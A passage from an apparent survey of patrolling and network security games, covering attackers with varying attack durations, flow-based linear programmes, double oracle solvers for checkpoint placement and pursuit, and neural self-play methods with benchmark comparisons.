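Most of this advantage comes from the attacker not seeing the defender, rather than from the random attack times. An attacker who saw the defender leave would know which cycle to expect and how long he had. The method therefore suits settings where the attacker can't watch, such as a submarine hiding from a helicopter that lowers its sonar at one place after another. Lin and colleagues recommend it for up to 20 locations, because one defender has little chance of catching anyone on a larger map. *Optimal Patrol to Uncover Threats in Time When Detection Is Imperfect* (Lin, Atkinson and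 Glazebrook, 2014) extends the model to defenders who may overlook an attack.

### An attacker who decides how long to stay

A thief emptying a warehouse has no fixed attack time. The longer he stays, the more he takes and the more he risks. Yang, Tsai and colleagues (2019), in *Patrol Scheduling Against Adversaries with Varying Attack Durations*, let the attacker choose the place, the starting time and the duration. He gains *h*(*t*) in the *t*-th time unit of his stay. If the defender arrives, the attacker keeps what he has gained but pays a penalty *M*. When the defender is at location *i*, an attacker at target *j* therefore expects to gain in time unit *t*

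*h*(*t*) × P(the defender has not arrived before *t*) − *M* × P(he first arrives exactly at *t*).

Adding this up over the stay gives the attacker's payoff, and he picks the duration with the highest total.

Suppose the attacker gains 1 per time unit at either end of the line A–X–B, and knows where the defender is but not which way the defender will turn next. If the defender goes back and forth, the attacker can strike A when the defender is there and safely leave after 3 units. If the defender instead flips a coin at X to choose a direction, only the first unit is safe, because the defender may return in the second.

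| Penalty | Attacker's gain, back and forth | Attacker's gain, coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 or more | 3 | 1 |

Without a penalty, the attacker stays until the defender finds him, so only the average time until the defender arrives matters, and the two patrols are equally good. With a high penalty, an unpredictable patrol protects the targets because the attacker won't risk staying.

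When there is no penalty and the gain per time unit is constant, Yang and colleagues derive simple expressions for positional patrols, depending on what the attacker sees:

- If he sees where the defender is, he gains the longest average time that the defender needs from any location to any target, multiplied by that target's value. The researchers report that nobody knows how to minimise this in general.
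- If he has to strike a chosen target just after a visit, his gain depends on the average time between visits. When every link takes one unit, the defender should visit targets in proportion to their value. With targets worth 1, 2 and 3, he spends a sixth, a third and a half of his visits on them, and the attacker gains 6 on average at each.
- If he sees nothing, Yang and colleagues say he gains the highest target value times the Kemeny constant, which is the average time the defender needs to reach a location drawn at random according to how often he visits each.

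The second result is easy to misuse. Klaška and colleagues describe a defender who guards two neighbouring targets and stays where he is with probability 0.99 at each step. Each target gets a visit every two steps on average, as it would if he alternated, but he takes 100 steps on average to move from one to the other. An attacker who waits until he has just left a target and then attacks it gains far more than the average time between visits suggests.

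The third result is wrong in general, because the Kemeny constant averages over locations, while the attacker picks the worst one for the defender. The coin-flip patrol has a Kemeny constant of 2.5, but an attacker who strikes A at a random moment has 3.5 units on average before the defender arrives. Both numbers are (*n* + 1)/2 for a tour that visits all *n* targets in *n* moves, and such a tour is still the best patrol when all targets are equally valuable.

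With penalties or changing gains, the problem is at least as hard as with fixed attack times, because a fixed attack time *d* is the special case where the attacker gains nothing for *d* time units and receives the whole value in the next one. Yang and colleagues therefore look for patrols that keep the longest gaps between visits short but also make the next stop hard to predict. Their simplest method computes a short tour of all targets and skips each stop with a fixed probability. More skipping makes the patrol less predictable but lengthens the gaps. Another method tracks how much an attacker could have collected at each target since the last visit and picks the next stop at random, favouring moves that keep these amounts low.

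Yang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Patrol Security Game*, add a neural network that takes a map and outputs a tour one stop at a time. Training rewards short tours, with a bonus for unpredictable choices. They trained the network on random maps of 10 targets, which took about 80 minutes on one graphics card, then used it on larger maps without further training.

They compared these methods with two standard patrols, one that minimises the Kemeny constant and one that is as random as possible. The tests used random maps of 30 targets and the 77 neighbourhoods of Denver, with gains based on crime records. When gains grew in proportion to the length of the stay and the penalty was 2.18, the attacker gained about 0.25 against the neural network's patrols and about 4 against the patrol with the lowest Kemeny constant. When gains were constant, the patrol with the lowest Kemeny constant did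 about as well as the new methods unless the attacker could see the defender. No method was best in every test. The method that tracks the attacker's possible gains did best at high penalties when the attacker could see at least part of the patrol, but was the weakest of the new methods on large maps.

The new methods also scaled better. With constant gains, no penalty and an attacker who sees the defender, the tour-based and learned patrols still performed well on maps of 200 targets. On maps of 100 or more targets, the random patrol let the attacker gain more than 100 times as much as a fixed tour did. The solver for the Kemeny constant failed to converge on maps of more than 100 targets. The comparison somewhat favours the new methods, since each produced 8 to 10 patrols with different settings for every test. None of the new methods guarantees how close its patrols are to the best one.

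### Damage that grows until the defender arrives

An attacker who sets a fire or punches a hole in a fuel tank can leave immediately, and the damage grows until the defender finds it. Klaška and colleagues therefore score a patrol by the expected time to discovery multiplied by the damage per unit of time at that target. The defender no longer has a deadline to misjudge, but still has to know how fast damage grows at each target relative to the others. As in the usual model, the attacker observes the patrol.

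Their example is the line A–X–B, with damage at B growing twice as fast as at A. If the defender follows any fixed route, the attacker waits until he leaves B to visit A. The defender needs at least 4 units to return to B, so the damage is at least 8. A defender without memory who goes from X to A with probability 0.3 lowers the expected damage to 7.7. A defender with memory does much better if he always goes on to B after visiting A, and flips a coin at X to choose between A and B after visiting B. He then returns to B after 2 or 4 units, 3 on average, and the expected damage is 6.

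Scoring a patrol is simpler than with a fixed attack time. Regstar, the earlier program of Klaška and colleagues, has to track the probability of every possible arrival time up to the deadline. Here the program needs only one average per state, and these averages solve a set of linear equations. For the coin flip and target A, let *x* and *b* be the average times to reach A from X and from B:

*b* = 1 + *x* and *x* = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (1 + *b*), which gives *x* = 3 and *b* = 4.

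If the attacker strikes A as the defender leaves X for B, the defender takes 5 units on average to reach A. On the fixed back-and-forth route, the defender takes at most 4, so that route is better here if costs are equal.

The theory is harder because damage can grow without limit if a patrol neglects a target, so a small error in the probabilities might matter far in the future. Klaška and colleagues prove that an optimal patrol exists and that small errors do little harm, because an optimal patrol rarely leaves any target alone for long. If the lowest achievable damage is *V* and an attack on any target does 1 unit of damage per time unit, the chance that a target goes unvisited for 2*V* time units is at most 1/2, for 4*V* at most 1/4, and so on. From this they prove that finite-memory patrols can come arbitrarily close to the optimum.

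A gradient search over finite-memory patrols took only seconds per step on maps of 100 locations, but it often got stuck. On a regular map of an airport with 60 gates, 30 halls and a central hub, the obvious patrol is a repeated round trip of all the gates, which reaches any gate within 180 moves. After 500 steps of optimisation, the patrols the search found were 33 per cent worse than the round trip on average, and the best of 30 was 20 per cent worse.

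### Hidden attacks at distant sites

A hidden listening device also does harm until someone finds it, and the defender may have to search sites that are far apart. Mellor and colleagues model this with a travel time between each pair of sites and a detection rate λ at each site. If λ is 0.5 per hour, finding an attack there takes 2 hours of searching on average. The defender chooses the order of visits and how long to search each site. The attacker may know this schedule but never knows where the defender currently is, and he picks the site where he expects to stay hidden longest.

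If travel takes no time, the exact solution is for the defender to divide his attention continuously among the sites, giving each a share proportional to 1/λ. The expected time to discovery is then the sum of 1/λ over all sites. With rates λ of 1, 1 and 2, he gives the sites 40, 40 and 20 per cent of his time and finds any attack after 2.5 time units on average. The sum is also a lower bound when travel takes time, since travel can only hurt the defender.

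With travel times, the paper optimises only certain kinds of cycle. In a simple cycle, the defender visits each site once per round. If the round takes *c* units in all, he is away from a site for *a* of them, and one search finds an attack there with probability *q*, then the expected time to discovery is

1/λ + (*a*/*c*) × (1/λ − *a*/2 + *a*/*q*).

Short searches waste time on travel and miss more attacks, while long ones leave the other sites unsearched for too long. For two sites one unit apart, both with λ = 1, the best search lasts 2.7 units, which gives *q* = 0.93 and an expected time to discovery of 3.3. If travel took no time, the expected time to discovery would be 2.

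When the sites differ, the algorithm first fixes the total search time per round. It then moves time from the best protected site to the worst protected one until all sites are equally protected, and repeats this for different totals. This finds the best total only if the result improves steadily as the total rises to that value and worsens steadily beyond it. The researchers saw this pattern in all their computations but have not proved it.

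On a line, the defender passes the inner sites twice per round, so he can search them in both directions. Mellor and colleagues prove that the best sweep of this kind always beats the best simple cycle on a line. For three sites one unit apart, all with λ = 1, the sweep shortens the time to discovery from 5.9 to 5.7.

Neither kind of cycle is always best. In one example, four sites form a ring, with two close together on one side and two on the other side far away. A defender following the best simple cycle takes 21.4 units on average to find an attack. Visiting both sites on one side twice before crossing over reduces this to 16.5. The researchers found this pattern by looking at the map, and no general method for finding the best pattern is known.

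A fixed cycle also depends on the attacker never seeing the defender. In the two-site example, an attacker who strikes just as the defender leaves would stay hidden for 6.0 units on average instead of 3.3.

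## How are games with a time limit solved without listing every route?

A night shift or a car chase ends at a known time, so each player has a finite number of routes, but usually far too many to list in a payoff table. Some solvers avoid the full table by describing a random patrol with probabilities on links instead of on whole routes. Others start with a handful of routes and add another only when it would improve the solution.

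### Patrols as flows

A time-expanded network contains one copy of the map for each time step. Links connect each location in one copy to the locations the defender can reach in the next, so every route becomes a path through the copies. With 50 locations, three exits each and 20 moves, the network has 50 × 3 × 20 = 3,000 links.

Let *f*(*i*, *j*, *t*) be the probability that the defender moves from *i* to *j* at step *t*. These probabilities behave like water flowing through pipes. One unit enters at the start of the shift, divided among the starting locations however the defender likes, and after that the amount flowing into each location always equals the amount flowing out. Any flow that obeys this rule describes a random patrol. A defender at *i* at step *t* moves to *j* with probability proportional to *f*(*i*, *j*, *t*), so he needs to know only the time and his location.

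If an attack lasts one step and the attacker doesn't watch, a linear programme finds the best patrol. It maximises *v* under the flow rule and the condition that, for every target *u* and every step *t*,

sum over all locations *i* of *f*(*i*, *u*, *t*) ≥ *v*.

The sum is the probability that the defender reaches *u* at step *t*, which is also the probability that he catches an attack there at that moment. A programme with 3,000 unknowns is small by today's standards.

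If the targets move, as ferries do, the condition for each step applies to the ferry's location at that step. Fang, Jiang and Tambe used flows of this kind in 2013 to protect moving targets against an attacker who picks a target and a moment. Separate flows are not enough for several defenders, because two of them may guard the same ferry at the same time, and adding their probabilities counts that protection twice. *Solving zero-sum security games in discretized spatio-temporal domains* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2014) reported that earlier algorithms for several moving defenders and targets did not scale up. *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Spatio-Temporal Security Games* later gave a way to find the defender's best strategy in polynomial time for the case where all targets and defenders move along a line.

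### Why longer attacks break the programme

Suppose two neighbouring targets, A and B, each have attack time 2, and the attacker doesn't watch the defender. The defender could alternate between the targets, tossing a coin to decide where to start, or toss a coin to choose one target and stay there. Either way, the defender is at each target with probability 1/2 at every step. But alternating catches every attack, because the defender visits both targets in any two steps, while staying at one target catches only half.

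The probabilities of being at A determine the average number of visits to A during an attack, which is one for both patrols, but not the probability of at least one visit. The defender who stays in one place makes two visits half of the time and none the other half.

For attack time 2, the flows on the links are still enough to calculate the chance of catching an attack. The defender catches an attack on A if the move he makes during it starts or ends at A, so the programme can add up the flow on all the links that touch A. The alternating patrol uses only the links between A and B, so all of its flow counts. The other patrol puts half of its flow on staying at B, and that half doesn't count.

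Attack time 3 defeats the links as well. On the line A–X–B, the defender can go back and forth from a random starting point, or he can toss a coin every time he is at X. Under both patrols, each of the four possible moves has probability 1/4 at every step, so the flows are identical. Going back and forth catches an unobserving attacker with probability 3/4, as shown earlier. The coin-tossing defender does worse:

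- With probability 1/4 he is at A at the first of the three steps.
- With probability 1/2 he is at X at the first step, and he then goes to A half of the time.
- With probability 1/4 he is at B at the first step, and he reaches A by the third step half of the time.

The total is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 5/8. A programme that uses only the flows on single links can't distinguish the two patrols.

An exact programme has to track sequences of *d* consecutive locations, where *d* is the attack time, and make sure overlapping sequences agree. The table shows how many unknowns this takes per time step on a map of 50 locations with three exits each.

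| Attack time | Sequences to track per time step |
|---|---|
| 2 | 150 |
| 3 | 450 |
| 5 | 4,050 |
| 10 | 984,150 |
| 20 | about 58 billion |

The method therefore suits games with long shifts and short attacks. When an attack can take up most of the shift, the programme is almost as large as the payoff table it was meant to replace.

### When both players move

Flows can describe the attacker's movements too. In *Layered Graph Security Games*, by Černý, Ling and colleagues (2024), each player chooses a path through his own time-expanded network. The framework covers pursuit, smuggling past a front line, and a bomber who must stay at his target for some time to set up the device. This set-up time is an attack time, and they model it by adding extra copies of each target that record how long the bomber has been at work.

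How hard such a game is to solve depends on what happens when the players meet. If the attacker is penalised for every meeting, as a driver can be fined several times for speeding, the payoffs add up link by link. A flow is then enough to describe each player's strategy, and Černý and colleagues show that a linear programme finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. If the first meeting ends the game, finding an equilibrium is NP-hard. Patrols against attacks of more than one step are of this harder kind, because a second visit during the same attack adds nothing. Pursuits are too, even when the attacker needs no time at his target, because he can run into the defender at many points on his route.

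A small example from the same paper shows why flows fail here. The attacker passes two forks and takes the upper or the lower branch at each. The defender guards either both upper branches or both lower branches, and does best to choose by tossing a coin. The attacker does best to toss a coin once and take the same side at both forks, which lets him escape half of the time. If he tossed a new coin at each fork, he would use every branch as often as before but escape only a quarter of the time, because both tosses would have to avoid the guarded side. An attacker who gets through the first fork on the upper branch knows that the defender is guarding the lower ones, so he should take the upper branch again, but he can only do this if he remembers the first fork.

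In the example, the two players move on different networks. Černý and colleagues conjecture that memory becomes unnecessary if both players have the same links, all targets are equally valuable, and the defender catches the attacker only when both are on the same link. Their experiments support this, but they have no proof.

### Adding routes only when they help

When flows are not enough, a solver has to work with whole routes, but it may need only a few of them. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) applies this idea to Mumbai, where the police began setting up random checkpoints after the 2008 attacks. In the game, an attacker chooses a route from the coast to one of several targets, and the defender places a fixed number of checkpoints on roads. The checkpoints don't move, and the attacker knows how likely each placement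 is but not which one the defender has chosen that day.

The method, called double oracle, works as follows:

1. Start with a few checkpoint placements and a few routes.
2. Solve the small game made up of only these, with an ordinary payoff table.
3. Find the defender's best response to the attacker's current mixture of routes, among all possible placements. Do the same for the attacker, among all possible routes.
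4. Add both responses to the small game and go back to step 2. Stop when neither player's best response does better than he already does in the small game.

At that point neither player can gain by changing his strategy, so the solution of the small game is an equilibrium of the full one. The method always stops, because in the worst case it adds every placement and route. In optimisation, the version in which only one player's list grows is called column generation.

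The best responses also bound how far the current solution is from optimal. The defender's current mixture guarantees the payoff he gets when the attacker best responds to it, and he cannot guarantee more than his own best response earns against the attacker's current mixture. The value of the full game lies between these two payoffs.

Suppose the attacker has to pass ten forks in a row, and at each one he can take an upper or a lower street to the next. He has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes. The defender can put one checkpoint on any of the 20 streets. The table shows a possible run that starts with a checkpoint on the upper street at the first fork and an attacker who always takes the upper street. The value is the probability of catching him.

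| Round | Checkpoint positions | Routes | Value of the small game | Bounds on the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upper street, fork 1 | Always upper | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | Upper street, fork 1 | Always upper, always lower | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | Both streets, fork 1 | Always upper, always lower | 1/2 | 1/2 to 1/2 |

In round 1, the attacker's best response is to avoid the checkpoint, for example by always taking the lower street. In round 2 he uses only that route, so the defender adds a checkpoint on a lower street as a second option. In round 3 both players mix their two options evenly. The attacker can't do better with another route, because each of the 1,024 routes uses exactly one of the two streets at the first fork. The defender can't do better with another position, because every street belongs to exactly one of the attacker's two routes. The solver therefore stops after using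 only two routes.

Several responses were equally good in round 2, and the solver happened to pick a helpful one. If it had put the new checkpoint on the lower street at the fifth fork, the attacker could have passed both positions safely by taking the lower street at the first fork and the upper one at the fifth. The solver would then have needed more rounds.

A general result on payoff tables guarantees that some equilibrium uses no more routes than the defender has options, which is 20 in this example. With four checkpoints on 600 roads, the defender has about 5 billion options, so this limit is too high to be useful. Equilibria often stay small on real maps, but this has been observed rather than proved.

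### How hard is it to find a best response?

With a single checkpoint, both best responses are easy to compute. The defender picks the road that the attacker is most likely to use. The attacker picks the route with the smallest total checkpoint probability, which a shortest-path algorithm finds by treating each road's probability as its length.

With several checkpoints, the attacker may pass two on the same route. The second makes no difference because the first has already caught him, so the simple sum is wrong. Jain and colleagues prove that computing a best response then becomes NP-hard for both players, even with one starting point and one target.

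The proof for the defender uses the set cover problem, which asks whether *k* of the given sets together contain every element. Each element becomes a route the attacker uses, and each set becomes a road shared by the routes of its elements. The defender can catch the attacker on every route with *k* checkpoints exactly when *k* sets cover all the elements.

The proof for the attacker uses the SAT puzzles described earlier. The map is a chain of junctions. Some neighbouring junctions are joined by three parallel roads, one for each condition in a clause. The others are joined by two, labelled "*x* is true" and "*x* is false" for some variable *x*. For each variable *x*, the defender has one plan that blocks every road labelled "*x* is true" and another that blocks every road labelled "*x* is false". He uses all plans equally often.

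The attacker must take one of the two roads for every variable, so at least half of the plans catch him. Exactly half catch him only if he never uses both labels of the same variable. The labels on his route then give a solution to the puzzle. A fast way to find his best route would therefore also be a fast way to solve any SAT puzzle.

A game can be easy to solve even when its best responses are hard to compute. Suppose all targets are equally valuable, and let *c* be the smallest number of roads whose closure would cut off every route. A defender with *k* checkpoints can place them at random on these *c* roads and catch any attacker with probability at least *k*/*c*. By a classical theorem, the map also contains *c* routes, no two of which share a road. An attacker who picks one of these routes at random meets a checkpoint with probability at most *k*/*c*. The value of the game is therefore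 *k*/*c*, which a computer can find quickly. In the example with ten forks, *c* is 2. The argument fails if the targets have different values, and it doesn't cover defenders who move.

In the general case, Jain and colleagues compute best responses with integer programmes that have a yes-or-no variable for each road and another variable for each plan the opponent currently uses. These programmes are manageable only while the small game stays small.

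### The cost of adding up probabilities

RANGER, an earlier method for the same checkpoint problem, used one probability per road and added these up along a route. Jain and colleagues use a small map to show how this can go wrong. Three parallel roads lead from the coast to a target worth 1, and a single road leads from there to a target worth 2. The defender has two checkpoints.

RANGER checks each parallel road with probability 3/5 and the last road with probability 1/5. It calculates that an attacker heading for the second target is caught with probability 4/5, so he gains 0.4. But whenever one checkpoint is on the last road, the other is on a parallel road, and an attacker who takes that parallel road passes both. If he picks a parallel road at random, the real probability of catching him is 11/15, and he gains 8/15, or 0.53. The best placement limits him to 0.44. Jain and colleagues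 put his gain under RANGER at 0.8 or more, but only because they mistakenly limit the probability of catching him to 3/5.

Their main conclusion doesn't depend on this figure. If the second target is worth 100 instead of 2, the attacker gains at least 17 against RANGER. A defender who always checks the last road, and one of the parallel roads at random, limits that gain to 2/3. The defender's loss under RANGER grows without limit as the second target becomes more valuable. RANGER also did badly on real maps. On a part of Mumbai with 45 junctions, its placement fell short of the optimum in 90 per cent of the tests, by 215 on average, where targets were worth 500 on average.

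### Running times on real maps

The table shows how long the double oracle took to find exact solutions for parts of southern Mumbai on a desktop computer of the time.

| Junctions | 1 checkpoint | 2 checkpoints | 3 checkpoints | 4 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 second | 6 seconds | 23 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 129 | 7 seconds | 33 seconds | 8 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 252 | 17 seconds | 10 minutes | 34 minutes | 9.5 hours |

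The largest map has at least a trillion routes, so the payoff table would not fit into memory. Computing best responses took almost all of the time. Starting from a carefully chosen placement didn't help, but stopping early did. On an artificial map with 50 junctions and two checkpoints, the exact solution took 310 rounds, but after about 210 the bounds were within 1 per cent of the largest target value.

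Černý and colleagues used the same approach when both players move. They ran the solver on each game until the bounds were 0.001 apart, for up to six hours. A linear programme for the whole payoff table failed even on games of modest size. The final small games contained only about two to five times as many routes as the equilibrium used, so the solver had added few unnecessary ones. On a map of Lower Manhattan with 87 junctions, stopping each best-response search after one second and using the best route found so far made the solver up to about three times as fast.

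Their tests show that the number of routes is a poor predictor of how hard a game is to solve. They modelled a state park with 138 locations, where poachers must spend time at a spot to make a kill. At around ten billion routes, a longer time limit sometimes made the game quicker to solve. The extra time let the poachers reach a spot next to a rich animal habitat, and they then went there almost every time. When the researchers capped the value of such spots, the effect disappeared.

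The attacker's incentives also affect how hard a game is to solve. In one set of games on a 5 × 5 grid, the attacker had to leave through an exit without being caught, and researchers varied how much he gained or lost by taking longer. When he lost by delaying, he hurried to an exit and the game was fairly easy to solve. When he gained by staying, like a raiding party that does more damage the longer it remains, he had to be very unpredictable, and the solver's running time rose steeply.

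Shrinking the road network before solving the game also saves time. *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games* proposes this because existing solvers could handle tens of thousands of roads but sometimes took days or longer. In the example with ten forks, the defender loses nothing by ignoring nine of them.

### Chasing a getaway car

In a chase, the attacker's travel time to an exit corresponds to the attack time. Suppose a robber needs 6 minutes to reach the north exit of a town and 9 minutes to reach the south exit. A police car can reach either exit in 5 minutes, and the drive from the north exit to the south exit takes 3. The car can wait at the north exit until minute 6 and, if the robber hasn't come, reach the south exit at minute 9, when he would arrive. The police catch him whichever way he goes. If the drive between the exits takes 4 minutes, the car arrives too late. The police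 can then cover only one exit, and the best they can do is choose it by tossing a coin.

This plan works only if the robber never stops. If he hid for a minute on the way north, he would get through after the car had left. *MLN-EIGS* (Samanta, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by assuming that he keeps moving until he reaches an exit. It studies escape interdiction, in which a robber flees from a known crime scene to one of several exits, and police cars try to be at a junction at the same time as him. Zhang and colleagues solved this game exactly in 2017, using a double oracle with integer programmes for both best responses.

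Samanta and colleagues replace both programmes with faster methods on a time-expanded network. For the robber, they calculate the probability that a police car is at each junction at each time, then multiply his chances of getting past each junction on a route. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a shortest-path algorithm can find the best route.

The result, which they call exact, is exact only if the chances of meeting the police at different junctions are independent. These chances all depend on which plan the police choose, which causes the same problem as with the alternating defender. Suppose the robber's route passes two junctions, and the police are at each of them at the right moment with probability 1/2. If one plan covers both junctions and the other covers neither, the police catch him half of the time. If each plan covers a different junction, they always catch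 him. The formula gives 3/4 in both cases.

For the police, the method sends a car to the nearest place and time at which it can intercept a route not yet covered, and repeats this until time runs out. The method may not find the best patrol, and deciding whether one car can intercept every route on a list is NP-complete.

They tested the method with four police cars in central Kolkata, on a map of 461 junctions and 1,020 one-way links. In 12 of the 25 cases, the robber could reach an exit in time. The exact solver took between 2 and 15 seconds on these, and the new method between 0.3 and 3.2 seconds. That is a real gain in speed, but the tests say little about the quality of the solutions:

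- In all 12 cases, the exact solver found that the police could catch the robber either every time or never, so none of the cases tested whether the method randomises well.
- In five of them, the police could always catch him, but the new method gave probabilities between 0.62 and 0.91.
- Two pairs of cases have identical inputs but different results. In one pair, the new method's value is 0.62 the first time and 1 the second.
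- In the other 13 cases, no exit was within reach, and the method still reported probabilities of catching the robber between 0.40 and 0.91.

### Whole cities

Some solvers for urban pursuit train neural networks to find good responses but still begin by listing every route the attacker might take. *GraphChase* (Zhuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how this approach scales with grid size. Listing the routes became a heavy burden on grids larger than 20 × 20. On a 30 × 30 grid, it had not finished after two days, and on a 100 × 100 grid, none of the solvers finished training within several days.

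Solvers avoid listing every route because the number of routes grows quickly with the size of the grid. An attacker who crosses from corner to corner without detours has 924 routes on a 7 × 7 grid, about 35 billion on a 20 × 20 grid, and about 30 million billion on a 30 × 30 grid.

*Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* (Zhuang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing every route by building each one junction at a time. At every junction, the attacker's neural network takes the route so far as input and gives a probability for each possible next junction. The probability of a whole route is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the program can draw random routes without listing the others. A second network places the checkpoints one by one in the same way. Because the attacker's network takes the whole route so far as input,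 it can also learn plans that need memory, such as staying on the same side at both forks.

The method plays many random games and adjusts both networks to reduce a measure of error, without calculating best responses during training. This error is smallest at an equilibrium, apart from the effect of a small reward for randomness that fades during training. A plan that happens to succeed a few times early on can quickly take over, and the networks then learn little from other plans. To prevent this, the program draws a plan, sets it aside, and learns from a different one. Without this step, training got stuck at a worse solution.

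On maps with up to 64 junctions and about 20,000 routes, the researchers could calculate exploitability, or how much the players could still gain by switching to a best response. The tree-based method came about as close to an equilibrium as a similar method that lists every route, and it was faster on the 64-junction maps. A double oracle with neural best responses did much worse.

The largest test used 10,000 junctions, 31,660 roads and a single checkpoint, with routes of up to 100 steps. The trained attacker got past the trained defender 75 per cent of the time. It got past the other defenders, which either came from the double oracle with neural best responses or chose roads at random, more than 99 per cent of the time. Training took four days, compared with two weeks for the neural double oracle.

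Zhuang, Meng and colleagues did not calculate exploitability on this map because they considered it impractical with so many routes. But the defender's exploitability would have been easy to calculate. With a single checkpoint, his strategy is one probability for each road, and a shortest-path algorithm can find the attacker's best route without listing the others, even with a limit on its length. The 75 per cent comes from one particular attacker, and a better one might get through more often.

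The best possible result could also have been calculated, because all targets on this map are equally valuable. If the limit on route length makes no difference, the value of the game depends only on how many roads the defender would have to close to cut off every route. If that number is four, letting 75 per cent of attackers through is the best any defender could do, but if it is two, the defender could have stopped half of them.

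## When do learned strategies help, and how can their quality be checked?

In the chases described so far, both players chose their routes before the game began. If they can see each other during the chase, for example through a tracking device on the robber's car, they can react, so a strategy has to give a move for every possible situation. A team of defenders on a city map faces too many situations for an exact solution, so researchers train neural networks to choose the moves. Trained networks respond within a fraction of a second and often beat simple rules, but their quality isn't guaranteed, and common tests can make them look much safer than they are.

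### What live information changes

In the earlier getaway example, with a 4-minute drive between the exits, the police could only toss a coin. If a helicopter shows them where the robber is, they can wait a minute to see which way he turns and still reach his exit in time, because they are 5 minutes away and he needs at least 6. If he turns back, they turn back too, so they always catch him. If only the robber can see where the other side is, he has to head for an exit the police aren't guarding.

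Reacting makes the game much larger. On a 7 × 7 grid, four defenders and one attacker can each wait or move to one of up to four neighbouring locations, which gives up to 5⁵ = 3,125 joint moves per step and about 10²¹ ways in which six steps can unfold. If all the players can see each other, though, only their current positions and the time left matter. Kumar, Guan and Tsiotras (2026), in *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs*, count about 13 million arrangements of the five players on this grid, and 14 billion on the 200-location map of the board game Scotland Yard. If the defenders can't see the attacker, the history matters again, because they have to work out where he might be from everything they have seen so far.

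Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*, cite a 1995 proof that deciding whether a team can always catch the attacker is EXPTIME-complete. This is a firmer obstacle than NP-hardness, because EXPTIME-complete problems are proven to have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

Chases become harder to solve as the number of defenders grows. For two or three defenders, Lu and colleagues solve a chase without exits by working backwards. Arrangements in which the defenders have already caught the attacker get the number 0. An arrangement gets the number 1 if the defenders have a joint move that catches him whatever he does, and higher numbers are assigned the same way. On a map of 500 locations, this takes about 10 seconds for two defenders but can take hours for three.

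### Regret, self-play and learned best responses

Regret minimisation plays the game many times. At each decision point, it calculates how much better each alternative move would have done, which is that move's regret, and then plays the moves with high regret more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium.

A team of four defenders with five moves each has 625 joint moves at every decision point. CFR-MIX, a solver from 2021, avoids storing them all by building the team's strategy from a separate strategy for each defender. Separate strategies can reduce protection when the defenders need to randomise together. Suppose two cars guard three exits, and the attacker picks an exit without seeing them. If the cars choose a pair of exits together at random, they cover each exit with probability 2/3. If each car chooses independently, they sometimes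 pick the same exit, and the highest probability of coverage they can guarantee at every exit is 0.618. This is the same problem as the earlier one with three cameras and attack time 2, with two cars in place of two time steps.

In neural self-play, both players learn by playing each other. If each learns only to beat the other's current strategy, their strategies can cycle, as from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Neural fictitious self-play therefore trains two networks for each player. One learns a best response by trial and error, and the other learns to imitate the average of all the responses learned so far. This average is the player's final strategy.

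A third family keeps the double oracle from the previous section but trains a neural network to find each best response. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, note that the double oracle converges to an equilibrium if the best responses are exact. With learned best responses, it can stop too early because training failed to find an available improvement.

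Their own games are about defending computer networks of up to 20,000 devices. A small neural network scores the devices, and the solver considers moves only on the highest-scoring few, whose number grows with the logarithm of the computer network's size. They prove that if limiting a player to this shortlist lowers their payoff by at most *ε* at each decision, the total loss is at most *ε*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor. With *γ* = 0.99, the bound is 100*ε*. It doesn't include learning error.

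### A drone that hides its battery level

*Energy as a Concealable State* (Mareddy, 2026) applies self-play to a patrol in which a drone guards four neighbouring targets on a 5 × 5 grid, far from its base. An attack takes 3 steps, and when it begins, an alarm tells the drone which target is under attack. Every move uses one unit of energy, so the drone regularly has to fly back to recharge. The attacker sees where the drone is but not how much energy it has left, so the drone benefits if the attacker cannot guess when it has to leave.

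When both players simply learned at the same time, the drone got worse. Over five runs, it stopped 25 per cent of attacks in the first half of training and 9 per cent in the second. Mareddy attributes part of this decline to a battery of only 12 units, but larger batteries barely helped. With 16 to 32 units, the drone stopped between 23 and 30 per cent of attacks on average, with no clear trend.

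With neural fictitious self-play and a battery of 20 units, the drone settled at a success rate of about 87 per cent in one run, although a second run was noisier. It was playing against an attacker who was learning at the same time, and Mareddy had not yet measured what a best response would achieve. With the same battery, a hand-written defender stopped 25 per cent of attacks by a worst-case attacker. Because the two figures come from different tests, they don't show that the learned drone is better.

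The hand-written defender's results are a floor on achievable security, because another defender may do better, although Mareddy calls them a ceiling. They were 0 with a battery of 8 or 12, 33 per cent with 16, 25 per cent with 20, and about 70 per cent with 28 or more, so they don't rise steadily with battery size, as the paper says they do. The experiments on whether the drone learns to hide its need to recharge were still unfinished.

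### Five solvers on the same maps

Solvers for urban pursuit each came with their own incompatible code, so Zhuang and colleagues built GraphChase to compare them. The platform covers every combination of who can see whom. In the benchmark, four defenders chase one attacker on small grids. The benchmark also includes chases on six city maps with 65 to 620 locations. The defenders win if they catch the attacker or if time runs out before he reaches an exit.

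The five solvers date from 2021 to 2024. CFR-MIX minimises regret, and NSG-NFSP uses neural fictitious self-play. NSGZero trains networks to guide a search through possible future moves. Pretrained PSRO first trains the defenders against many attackers, then runs a double oracle with learned responses. Grasper does the same but adds a network that takes the map as input and generates a strategy for it. The table shows the defenders' scores, where 1 means they always win.

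| Solver | 7 × 7 grid, best possible 0.5 | 7 × 7 grid, best possible 1 | Scotland Yard | Manhattan | Times Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained PSRO | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Grasper | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
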